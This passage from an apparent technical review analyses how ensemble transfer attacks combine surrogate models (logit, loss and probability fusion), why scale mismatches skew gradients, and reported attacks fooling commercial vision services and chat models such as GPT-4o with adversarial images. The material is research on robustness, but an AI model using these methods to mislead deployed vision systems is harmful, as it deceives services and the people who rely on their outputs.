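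Multiplying the logits by a constant α leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but affects the gradient twice. It pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which changes the residual, and it makes the logits change α times as fast with each pixel value. With two classes and an original lead of a, the size of a single surrogate's cross-entropy gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{\alpha a}}$$

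The gradient shrinks when the surrogate is confidently right, because the exponential outweighs the factor α, and grows by a factor of at least α when the surrogate is wrong.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates the effect on a single CIFAR-10 classifier by running 100 iterations of a cross-entropy attack with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, rounding made almost every entry of the gradient exactly zero, and the attack was ineffective. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, but it does not fix this problem because the sign of a zero entry is still zero. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack much stronger.

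A defender can cause this failure deliberately. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a temperature far below 1 makes a model overconfident and can disrupt an attacker's search. An attacker with full access to a surrogate can undo the scaling.

### One surrogate with its logits multiplied by five

Take two different networks, A and B, that sort images into two classes. Both start with a lead of 2 for the true class, and the gradients of their leads have the same size but different directions. Now multiply B's logits by 5, which raises its lead to 10 without changing any of its decisions. (If A and B were the same network, their gradients would be parallel, and the multiplication would not change the direction of the attack.)

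Each cell in the table gives the size of surrogate A's contribution to the pixel gradient in an untargeted attack, followed by B's. The values leave out factors that A and B share, so only the ratio within each cell matters.

| Leads of A and B | Logit fusion | Loss fusion | Probability fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 (both right) | 0.0025 / 0.012 | 0.12 / 0.0002 | 0.11 / 0.0002 |
| 0 and 0 (undecided) | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 2.5 |
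| −2 and −10 (both fooled) | 1.0 / 5.0 | 0.88 / 5.0 | 1.76 / 0.004 |

Under logit fusion, A and B share one residual, so B always contributes five times as much as A, or 83% of the total. The even spread that seemed to be an advantage of logit fusion in untargeted attacks therefore depends on the surrogates having similar scales.

Under loss fusion, B contributes 0.2% of the total while both surrogates are right and 85% once both are fooled. The two contribute equally when A's lead has fallen to about 0.5 and B's to 2.5. Loss fusion therefore gives B little weight while the attack still needs to fool it, and most of the weight afterwards.

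Under probability fusion, B's share also starts at 0.2%. B contributes more than A only while A's lead is between about 0.6 and −0.6. B's share then falls back to 0.2% because the weight $r_k$ shrinks along with B's probability for the true class.

At the start of an untargeted attack, a fivefold difference in scale therefore becomes a ratio of 5 under logit fusion but more than 500 under loss fusion. Logit fusion's bias towards large logits is fixed, while loss fusion's bias against them grows exponentially with the lead. This may be another reason logit fusion did better in the untargeted tests.

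A targeted attack begins in the last row of the table, where the target class trails in both surrogates. B contributes 5 times as much as A under logit fusion and 5.7 times as much under loss fusion, so neither rule has much of an advantage at first. With a margin loss, the residual has a constant size until the clip, so B contributes 5 times as much under either rule. However, a clip at a lead of 10 would stop the attack on B when the lead is equivalent to only 2 in its original logits. A fixed clip is therefore harder to reach for surrogates with small logits.

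### Why normalising the combined gradient does not help

In MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues divide the gradient by its L1 norm only after combining the surrogates. This divides every surrogate's contribution by the same number, so the ratio between A's and B's contributions stays the same.

The signed step can turn a moderate imbalance into near-total dominance by one surrogate. Where the two gradients have opposite signs for a pixel value, the step follows the sign of the larger entry. If the entries of both gradients followed independent normal distributions, with B's standard deviation five times A's, the step would follow A for only about 13% of the pixel values where the signs differ. At the start of loss fusion, with contributions of 0.12 from A and 0.0002 from B, it would follow B for about 0.1% of them.

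The division can still help indirectly. Under loss fusion, A dominates the gradient in the early iterations and B dominates it in the later ones. With μ = 1, the running total gives each iteration equal weight, so the final direction can reflect both surrogates even though each gradient mostly reflects one.

### Normalising each surrogate's gradient

An attacker can correct the imbalance directly by normalising each gradient before adding them up:

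$$g = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{\nabla_x J_k}{\|\nabla_x J_k\|}$$

This removes differences in logit scale, input gradient and loss range. It also removes differences in the size of the residual, so a surrogate that the image already fools gets as much weight as one that it doesn't.

Normalising each surrogate's part of the gradient before applying the attacker's weights also removes most of the difference between the fusion rules. Loss fusion and probability fusion become identical, because they differ only in how they weight each surrogate's residual. Logit fusion still uses the shared residual $q - e_y$, which distributes the gradient differently over the rival classes. With only two classes, there is just one rival, so all three rules become the same attack.

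Normalising each surrogate's contribution could help separate the two explanations for logit fusion's success in untargeted tests. If logit fusion then lost its lead over loss fusion, the main cause would be the even spread over surrogates. If it kept a lead, the main cause would more likely be that it pushes all the surrogates towards the same wrong classes.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduced CWA, which already uses a form of this remedy. CWA's inner loop attacks the surrogates one after another and divides each gradient by its L2 norm. The paper cites Dong and colleagues for the "varying scales of gradient norm", although they were describing variation across iterations, not across models. Because of the division, the inner loop increases the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients, which depends only on their direction, rather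 than their dot product, which also depends on their size.

The paper tested this inner loop with six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12. Against the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its success rate was nearly 30% higher than that of MI-FGSM with logit fusion. According to the paper, in the other attacks the rest of the surrogates "overwhelmed" the only one that resembled the victim. A gradient-scale mismatch could cause this, but so could having five ResNets and only one transformer. The inner loop also changes the order of the updates and adds a second momentum term, so the gain can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

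*TREND* proposes taking the sign of each surrogate's gradient before averaging. This equalises the sizes of the entries within each gradient and across surrogates, so every surrogate has equal weight at every pixel value. With two surrogates, the signs cancel wherever they differ, and those pixel values do not change. *TREND*'s stricter version, which requires the signs from all the surrogates to match, becomes less effective as the number of surrogates grows. If the signs were independent, those from five surrogates would match at only about 6% of the pixel values.

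### Temperatures and standardised logits

An attacker can also rescale the logits by giving each surrogate its own temperature $T_k$. In the example, a temperature of 5 for B restores its lead of 2, so both surrogates contribute equally under all three rules. Temperatures correct differences in logit scale, but not differences in input gradients between surrogates whose logits already match.

Under logit fusion, a temperature is just another way of setting a weight, because

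$$\sum_k w_k\, \frac{l_k}{T_k} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{T_k}\, l_k$$

The attacker could therefore choose the temperatures to match the surrogates' average gradient sizes instead of their logit scales. Under loss fusion, a temperature changes the residual and also multiplies the gradient by $1/T_k$, a factor that appears in the derivation by Weng and colleagues. This factor changes how much each surrogate contributes when their temperatures differ, but it has no effect with a single surrogate because the signed step uses only the gradient's sign.

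Under logit fusion, using the same temperature for all the surrogates leaves the ratio of their contributions at 5. Under loss fusion, a shared temperature of 5 reduces the leads from 2 and 10 to 0.4 and 2, and the initial contributions become 0.40 and 0.60, apart from a common factor. At very high temperatures, B would contribute five times as much as A throughout the attack, as it does under logit fusion.

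It is less clear how an attacker should choose separate temperatures. One option is to choose them so that the surrogates have the same average lead on ordinary pictures. The temperatures that work best for targeted attacks with one surrogate may be a poor guide. Weng and colleagues (2024) note that a temperature of 5 suited ResNet-50 and 10 suited DenseNet-121, although the two networks had similar logit spreads. The best temperature must therefore depend on something besides the spread.

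Standardising the logits avoids that choice by rescaling them separately for each picture:

$$\hat{l}_c = \frac{l_c - \mu}{\sigma\, T}$$

μ is the mean of the surrogate's logits and σ is their standard deviation. Weng and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean has no effect on cross-entropy, so only the division by σ matters. Multiplying all the logits by 5 also multiplies σ by 5, so the standardised logits do not change.

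The drawback of standardising is that σ grows as the target's logit rises during a targeted attack, which flattens the logits more and more. With a single surrogate, standardising beat the logit loss but did worse than a fixed temperature or dividing by the gap between the two highest logits. The two-class example is the most extreme case, because σ is always half the gap between the two logits. When T is 1, the standardised lead is therefore 2 or −2 whatever the picture, and an attacker who takes the gradient through σ would get zero.

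To solve this problem, Weng and colleagues divide the logits by a different factor:

$$C = \frac{l_{\max} - \mu}{\sigma\, T}$$

This calibration improved targeted transfer from single surrogates, but it would not equalise logit sizes across an ensemble. Multiplying a model's logits by 5 multiplies both $l_{\max} - \mu$ and σ by 5, so C stays the same and the calibrated logits are still five times as large. Dividing by σ alone or by the gap between the two highest logits would equalise them better, because both remove the scale.

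Another option is a loss that ignores scale. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* proposes the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$-\,\frac{l_y - \max_{j \ne y} l_j}{l_{(1)} - l_{(3)}}$$

Subscripts in brackets give the rank of a logit. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither this loss nor its pixel gradient. The paper compared DLR with the margin loss on single models trained to resist attacks. The margin loss was up to 21% worse on some models and never more than 5% better, which suggests that ignoring scale helps avoid occasional failures. With several surrogates, DLR would equalise their logit scales under loss fusion but not under logit fusion, where the surrogate with the largest logits would dominate the average before the attacker computed the loss.

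### Balancing by loss

Loss fusion also allows the attacker to weight each surrogate according to the size of its loss. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, use the weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\, L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of surrogate i and N is the number of surrogates. After weighting, every surrogate's loss equals the average. For losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses are 30.5. Apart from a common factor, these are the weights that Cao and colleagues used for vision transformers with an exponent of 1.

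Balancing works well if the losses differ because they use different units, but it can go wrong if they differ because one surrogate is more confident. The scaled-logit example shows both outcomes:

| Situation | Losses of A and B | Contributions before balancing | Contributions after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a targeted attack | 2.13 and 10.0 | 0.88 / 5.0 | 0.88 / 1.06 |
| Start of an untargeted attack | 0.127 and 0.000045 | 0.12 / 0.0002 | 0.12 / 0.63 |

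Balancing gives the surrogates almost equal influence in the targeted attack, but it overcorrects in the untargeted attack, giving B about five times the influence of A. If the attacker kept these weights until both surrogates were fooled, B would contribute about 16,000 times as much as A. An untargeted attacker would therefore have to recompute the weights during the attack.

The remedies compare as follows:

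| Remedy | Logit scale | Input gradients | Loss range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise each surrogate's gradient | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Temperature per surrogate | Removes | Only if chosen to match gradients | Not designed for this |
| Standardised logits | Removes | Leaves | Not designed for this |
| Weights balanced by loss | Removes partly | Leaves | Removes |

Other methods also change how much each surrogate counts, though not mainly to correct for differences in size. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, by Chen, Yin and colleagues, proposes AdaEA, which weights surrogates adaptively. SVRE, by Xiong and colleagues, uses variance reduction.

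### Detectors with losses sixty times apart

Cai, Tan and Asif tested the balancing formula on object detectors. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and YOLOv3's loss in targeted attacks was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. The victims were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. For each of 500 pictures with two to six objects, the attacker tried to make the victim label one object as something not in the picture. The attack succeeded if the victim reported the new label in roughly the right place.

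The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks with equal weights and with balanced weights. Neither attack adjusts its weights in response to the victim's answers. The last column is the average over the five victims. VOC and COCO are photo datasets with labelled objects.

| Pictures and cap | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 | 27.9% → 71.1% | 91.5% → 85.7% | 9.8% → 27.9% |
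| VOC, 20 | 40.1% → 82.7% | 92.2% → 89.8% | 17.1% → 43.0% |
| VOC, 30 | 43.4% → 85.3% | 91.1% → 90.2% | 19.1% → 48.0% |
| COCO, 10 | 19.6% → 57.2% | 79.7% → 65.3% | 4.6% → 16.0% |

With equal weights, YOLOv3 dominated the attack, which was far less effective against Faster R-CNN. Balancing made YOLOv3 slightly or moderately harder to fool but more than doubled the average success rate on the victims. On VOC, the balanced attack with a cap of 10 did better than the unbalanced one with a cap of 30.

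Balancing also helped when Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. With a cap of 20, it raised the average on the victims from 9.0% to 41.4%. In this case, both surrogates also became easier to fool.

The attacker used loss fusion throughout and changed only the weights, so this is the clearest evidence that a mismatch can ruin a transfer attack. It doesn't prove that equal influence is best, because Faster R-CNN may be the better surrogate for these victims, one of which, Libra R-CNN, belongs to the same family. In another test on VOC with a cap of 10, Faster R-CNN alone averaged 28.7% on the same victims, about the same as the balanced pair. The single-surrogate attack may have had more attempts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that adding YOLOv3 with equal weights hurt the attack and that balancing mainly undid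 the damage.

Adjusting the weights with up to five queries to the victim raised the balanced pair's average from 27.9% to 48.7%. The unbalanced pair reached 24.2% with the same number of queries. Starting from balanced weights still helped when the attacker could search for better ones, perhaps because a few small changes cannot correct a sixtyfold difference.

Cai and colleagues also attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They report that balancing had less effect on these models, but they do not compare success rates with and without it. The surrogates all used cross-entropy and a ResNet-50 backbone, and their losses had similar ranges, so the result is weak evidence about more varied sets.

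The paper also assumes that classifiers yield similar losses because they all use cross-entropy. This is roughly true at the start of a targeted attack, when every surrogate gives the target a very low probability. It is less plausible at the start of an untargeted attack, where the two surrogates' losses in the example differ by a factor of about 2,800.

### Measurements of real surrogates

Published measurements cover the direction of surrogates' gradients more than their size. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients of 18 convolutional networks and vision transformers using cosine similarity, which ignores size, and found that models with more similar architectures had more similar gradients. Xiong and colleagues also used cosine similarity, but on signed gradients, so size was removed before the comparison.

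*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research for the claim that vision transformers pass back relatively small gradients and that this hurts transfer. Its attack rescales gradients inside each network, amplifying those in the middle layers of convolutional networks and shrinking those in the weakest channels of transformers. This changes the balance within a network but does not make two networks' gradients equally large. None of these papers reports the gradient norms of convolutional networks and transformers side by side, so it is unclear whether they typically differ by a factor of 2 or 50.

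*TREND* shows the gradients for one picture in three versions of ResNet-18, one with ordinary input and two with input rounded to one or two bits. The sign of their average gradient almost matched the sign of one network's gradient. Taking the signs before averaging made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful. The advantage was clearest for small caps on the perturbation, such as 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale), and the other attacks came close at 0.03. However, the attacker had full access to the networks and was trying to fool their majority vote, so the experiment does not measure transfer to a hidden model.

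The effect of logit scale on the choice of fusion rule is still untested. None of the teams named here multiplied one classifier's logits by a constant and then compared the rules on a held-out victim. This test would be easy to run because rescaling changes the surrogate's influence but not its decisions. Based on the algebra, multiplying a surrogate's logits by 5 in an untargeted attack should make loss fusion give it almost no weight in the early steps, while logit fusion would give it too much. Which does more harm would probably depend on whether the rescaled surrogate resembled the victim.

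## Recent attacks and tests on deployed systems

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 use both logit fusion and loss fusion. Most use their rule because earlier work recommended it or because no other rule was possible with their surrogates.

### Rules taken over from earlier work

At each step, the Selective Ensemble Attack by Yang and colleagues draws four networks at random from a pool of 20, averages their logits with equal weights and takes an ordinary MI-FGSM step. Yang and colleagues give "simplicity and effectiveness" as their reason for averaging logits and cite Dong's team. The resulting images fooled eight victims 88.4% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% when the attacker used the same four networks at every step.

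Both attacks fused logits, so this gap measures the benefit of changing the surrogates, not the effect of the fusion rule. The attack is only partly an example of logit fusion, because it averages logits within a step but its momentum term adds up normalised gradients from different sets of networks across steps. With one network per step, all three rules would give the same image. Yang and colleagues varied the number of networks per step from 1 to 20 and found that random switching helped most when that number was small. With two networks per step, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, so an attacker can apparently get much of the benefit of a large pool without averaging many outputs at once.

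In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for images where the loss is high over a neighbourhood instead of at a sharp peak. For their ensemble test, they averaged the logits of two networks with equal weights, again citing Dong's team, and tested all six pairs from a set of four networks. The competing attacks used the same fused surrogates, so the test compares the attacks fairly but does not compare logit averaging with other fusion rules.

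Cao and colleagues write that averaging logits is the most effective of the three rules, but their own attack on vision transformers sums weighted losses, and so does their plain baseline. They credit the claim about logits to a later paper by Dong's team instead of the team's 2017 paper.

None of these papers compares averaging rules. An attack that uses a single rule can show that the rule works, but another rule might have done as well or better with the same surrogates and number of steps.

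Cao and colleagues ran experiments that help answer the earlier question of whether loss fusion transfers badly or is merely slow. They changed the weights and the step size separately, without their other refinements, and averaged the results over four attack algorithms and eight victims of each kind.

| Version of loss fusion | Transformer victims | Victims in the convolutional group |
|---|---|---|
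| Equal weights, step of 1.6 | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Weights that shrink as a surrogate's loss grows | 78.6% | 52.6% |
| Equal weights, step of 4.8 | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Both changes | 89.2% | 66.9% |

Larger steps helped about twice as much as better weights on the transformers, and almost four times as much on the other group. Once the steps were larger, reweighting added only 2.1 and 1.4 points. Plain loss fusion had evidently not finished optimising after ten steps of the usual size, which supports the view that slow progress causes part of its deficit in short untargeted attacks. Cao and colleagues did not run logit fusion with the larger step, so it is unclear how much of the deficit would remain. Ten steps of 4.8 could move a pixel value by 48, so the attack needs clipping, which the printed listing omits but the code presumably includes.

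### A weak baseline can flatter a new attack

The averaging rule used for the plain ensemble also affects how good a new attack looks. Three recent papers compared SVRE and AdaEA, two of the more elaborate ensemble attacks, with a plain average. All three used MI-FGSM with ten iterations and a perturbation cap of 16. The table gives average success rates on models outside the surrogate set.

| Paper | Rule in the plain average | Plain average | SVRE | AdaEA |
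|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Logit fusion | 72.6% | 79.8% | 73.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, transformer victims | Loss fusion | 75.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, convolutional group | Loss fusion | 57.9% | 80.9% | 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear | 52.2% | 51.4% | 52.6% |

AdaEA gained 12 to 17 points over averaged losses but only about one point over averaged logits. SVRE gained 22 to 23 points over averaged losses and 7 over averaged logits. The papers used different surrogates and victims, which could also explain some of the differences. But larger gains over averaged losses would be expected if averaging losses is a weak baseline for short untargeted attacks, so readers should check which averaging rule the baseline used before crediting a new method with the whole gain.

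The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues describes all three rules, but its benchmark compares eight ensemble attacks, not the rules. It labels the plain ensemble "Base" and cites the 2016 paper, which the review says averaged probabilities. The label may refer to ensembles in general, so the citation does not show which rule the benchmark used. The benchmark's code, the public TransferAttack library, would be a better guide.

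In the review's targeted test, the Base attack produced the target class at least 98.9% of the time on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16 and at most 0.9% of the time on the other nine models. If the surrogates were the same four as in the untargeted test, this does not look like loss fusion with cross-entropy, which would put most of the residual on VGG-16. Probability fusion would give VGG-16 little weight, and logit fusion could do the same if VGG-16's logits were small.

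Yang and colleagues report much higher targeted success rates for logit fusion. Their attack averaged 33.1% on four adversarially trained victim models, compared with 22.1% for fixed surrogates. But the paper defines success as misclassification. If it used that definition for targeted attacks too, these rates include images that the victim assigned to a wrong class other than the target, and they are not comparable with the review's.

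### Surrogates that share no class list

Some surrogates have no logits to average. An object detector returns a variable-length list of boxes, each with a position and class scores, and the third box from one detector may not correspond to the third box from another. Cai and colleagues therefore call the weighted loss the most generic of the three rules. It still needs suitable weights, as with the detectors whose losses differed by a factor of sixty.

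An attack cannot usefully average the embeddings of separately trained image encoders such as CLIP, which learn from pictures paired with captions. Embedding length varies between CLIP versions, from 512 numbers in the smaller ones to 1,280 in one of the largest. Even when two encoders' embeddings have the same length, their coordinates have unrelated meanings.

The scaling study by Liu and colleagues avoids this by comparing embeddings only within each encoder. Let $f_k(x)$ be encoder k's embedding of the altered picture, $x_{\text{tar}}$ a picture of the target and $x_0$ the original. With K encoders, the attacker solves

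$$\min_x\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1 - \cos\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so each term falls to zero as the altered picture comes to resemble the target in that encoder. (The paper writes the term as "sim" and minimises it, but the text explains that this means a cosine loss.)

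This loss handles differences between surrogates more gently than cross-entropy does. Multiplying all of an encoder's embeddings by five changes neither the cosine nor its pixel gradient, so the scale of the output drops out. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two embeddings, the derivative with respect to $f_k(x)$ has size

$$\frac{\sin\theta_k}{\|f_k(x)\|}$$

For two encoders with cosines of 0.9 and 0.2, the values of $\sin\theta_k$ are 0.44 and 0.98. The encoder further from the target therefore gets a little over twice the weight, ignoring differences in how strongly each embedding responds to the pixels. Under cross-entropy, a similar gap can make the weights differ by a factor of a thousand.

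An attacker could restore a shared class list by comparing each encoder's image embedding with the embeddings of the same set of captions, as CLIP does to classify images. The attacker could then average either logits or probabilities, but the attack would depend on the choice of captions.

An attacker whose surrogate models share a class list can use more than one kind of average. Korgialas and colleagues' July 2026 attack on deepfake detectors, for example, optimises summed losses but scores candidates by averaged probability.

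### What the scaling study averages

The scaling study, first posted in 2024 and since revised, also attacks ordinary classifiers. Liu and colleagues state the objective as a plain average of cross-entropy losses over up to 64 surrogates, and run 40 steps towards one of five targets: cat, car, ship, deer or bird. This makes it the largest example of loss fusion in a targeted attack. The updates, however, do not follow the gradient of that average. At each step, the attack does the following:

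1. Visit the surrogates one after another. For each, average the gradient over several copies of the picture with altered frequencies.
2. Divide that gradient by its L2 norm, add it to a running total and move the picture a little.
3. After the last surrogate, treat the whole round's movement as a single direction.
4. Add that direction to a second momentum term and take a signed step from where the last surrogate left the picture.

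The division in step 2 removes the only difference between loss fusion and probability fusion, so the study's success with many surrogates is not evidence for one over the other.

The study compares this optimiser with MI-FGSM, which gained less from additional surrogates. Liu and colleagues describe MI-FGSM in that comparison as backpropagating from the sum of the models' logits, so it may have been run with logit fusion instead of the averaged loss in the stated objective. Because the optimisers also differed, the comparison doesn't show whether the fusion rule affected the result.

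They explain this by conflict between the surrogates' gradients, which shrinks the average towards zero as the set grows from 1 to 30 models. A small gradient alone would not stop MI-FGSM, because each step uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. The conflict would have to weaken the attack by changing the gradient's direction, for example by leaving signs that reflect little more than noise.

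### Tests on commercial services

Several teams have tested whether adversarial images made with each of the three averaging rules fool systems that the attacker cannot inspect at all.

| Service and year | Surrogates and rule | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, 2016 | Several classifiers, probability fusion as stated | None per pixel | 76% got labels unrelated to the picture, 18% a label close to the target |
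| Google Cloud Vision, 2022 | 20 classifiers, loss fusion with queries | 12 | 91% got a different top label |
| Baidu's vision service, 2025 | 4 of 20 classifiers per step, logit fusion | 16 | 51% success |
| Qwen and ChatGLM, 2025 | The same | 16 | 52% and 50% got a different label |
| GPT-4o, posted in 2024 and since revised | 12 image encoders, loss fusion | 16 | 52% to 99% of descriptions mentioned the target |

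In the 2016 team's test on Clarifai, the images were made to be classified as a target class. Images made on VGG-16 alone drew unrelated labels 57% of the time and a label close to the target 2% of the time. Using several surrogates therefore helped most with the harder goal of getting a label close to the target.

Cai and colleagues used 100 pictures that Google's service labelled correctly and counted any change in the top label as success. The service returns about ten labels per picture, covering objects, activities, places and more. A switch from "dog" to "pug" would count as success, so 91% is an upper estimate of how often the answer was wrong. The figure is also not a pure transfer rate, because the attacker adjusted the surrogates' weights after seeing the service's answers. The average of 2.9 queries corresponds to the first attempt plus roughly one adjustment. An earlier method,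 which searches the internal code of a trained image generator, needed 8 queries in a similar test.

In the two-step test on Google's service from *Bag of Tricks* (2024), probability fusion and loss fusion would have had little time to diverge.

Yang and colleagues used 100 random pictures for each test. They asked Qwen and ChatGLM, two chat models that accept pictures, for a one-word label and counted an attack as successful if the word differed from the one for the original picture. A synonym would therefore count as a success, as would a change caused by the model's normal variation in wording. Fixed surrogates reached 40% on Qwen and 39% on ChatGLM, so switching surrogates added 11 or 12 points. On Baidu's service, switching raised the rate from 47% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 pictures.

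The flatness study by Zhang and colleagues also tested Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories. The attacker used a single surrogate, so the test can't compare averaging logits, probabilities or losses. It used 60 images, so a lead of five percentage points amounts to three images.

### The 90% rate on GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o in the abstract of their scaling study. They crafted the images on 12 encoders and asked each chat model to describe them. Another GPT model then judged whether the description mentioned the target. The table averages the results over the five targets.

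| Model | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 | Lowest and highest target at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% (car), 99% (cat) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% (car), 99% (cat) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% (car), 91% (cat) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% (car), 92% (cat) |

On GPT-4o, the success rate exceeded 90% for cat, bird and ship, but not for deer or car. These high rates also depend on the larger cap and a lenient measure of success. Under a stricter measure, an attack fails if the description mentions noise, poor quality or signs of editing. Liu and colleagues report the stricter measure only for the cap of 8, with success rates above 30% for most targets.

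A success at a cap of 16 is also somewhat hard to interpret. With many surrogates, the perturbation starts to look like the target. At a cap of 64 it shows recognisable fur, tyres and antlers, and the paper compares attacks with larger caps to image generation. A model that mentions a cat at a cap of 16 may partly be describing a faint cat that a careful person could also see. It would also help to know how often models mention the target when shown the unaltered pictures, since some of these may already contain a bird or a car.

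Neither this study nor those by Cai's and Yang's teams give dated versions of the services they attacked. Providers change such systems without notice, so the exact figures are hard to reproduce. The chat models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones. The results show that images crafted on public encoders could mislead leading commercial models of that time, but they do not show how often such images would mislead current models.

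These tests don't show which rule works best either, because each attack used only one rule, and the surrogates, goals, caps and measures all differed. A direct test would involve crafting one set of images per rule on the same classifiers and sending all three sets to the same service within a few days. It would have to be larger than the tests so far. At a success rate near 50%, reliably detecting a six-percentage-point difference takes about 1,100 images per rule if each rule is applied to different source images, and probably fewer if all three use the same ones.
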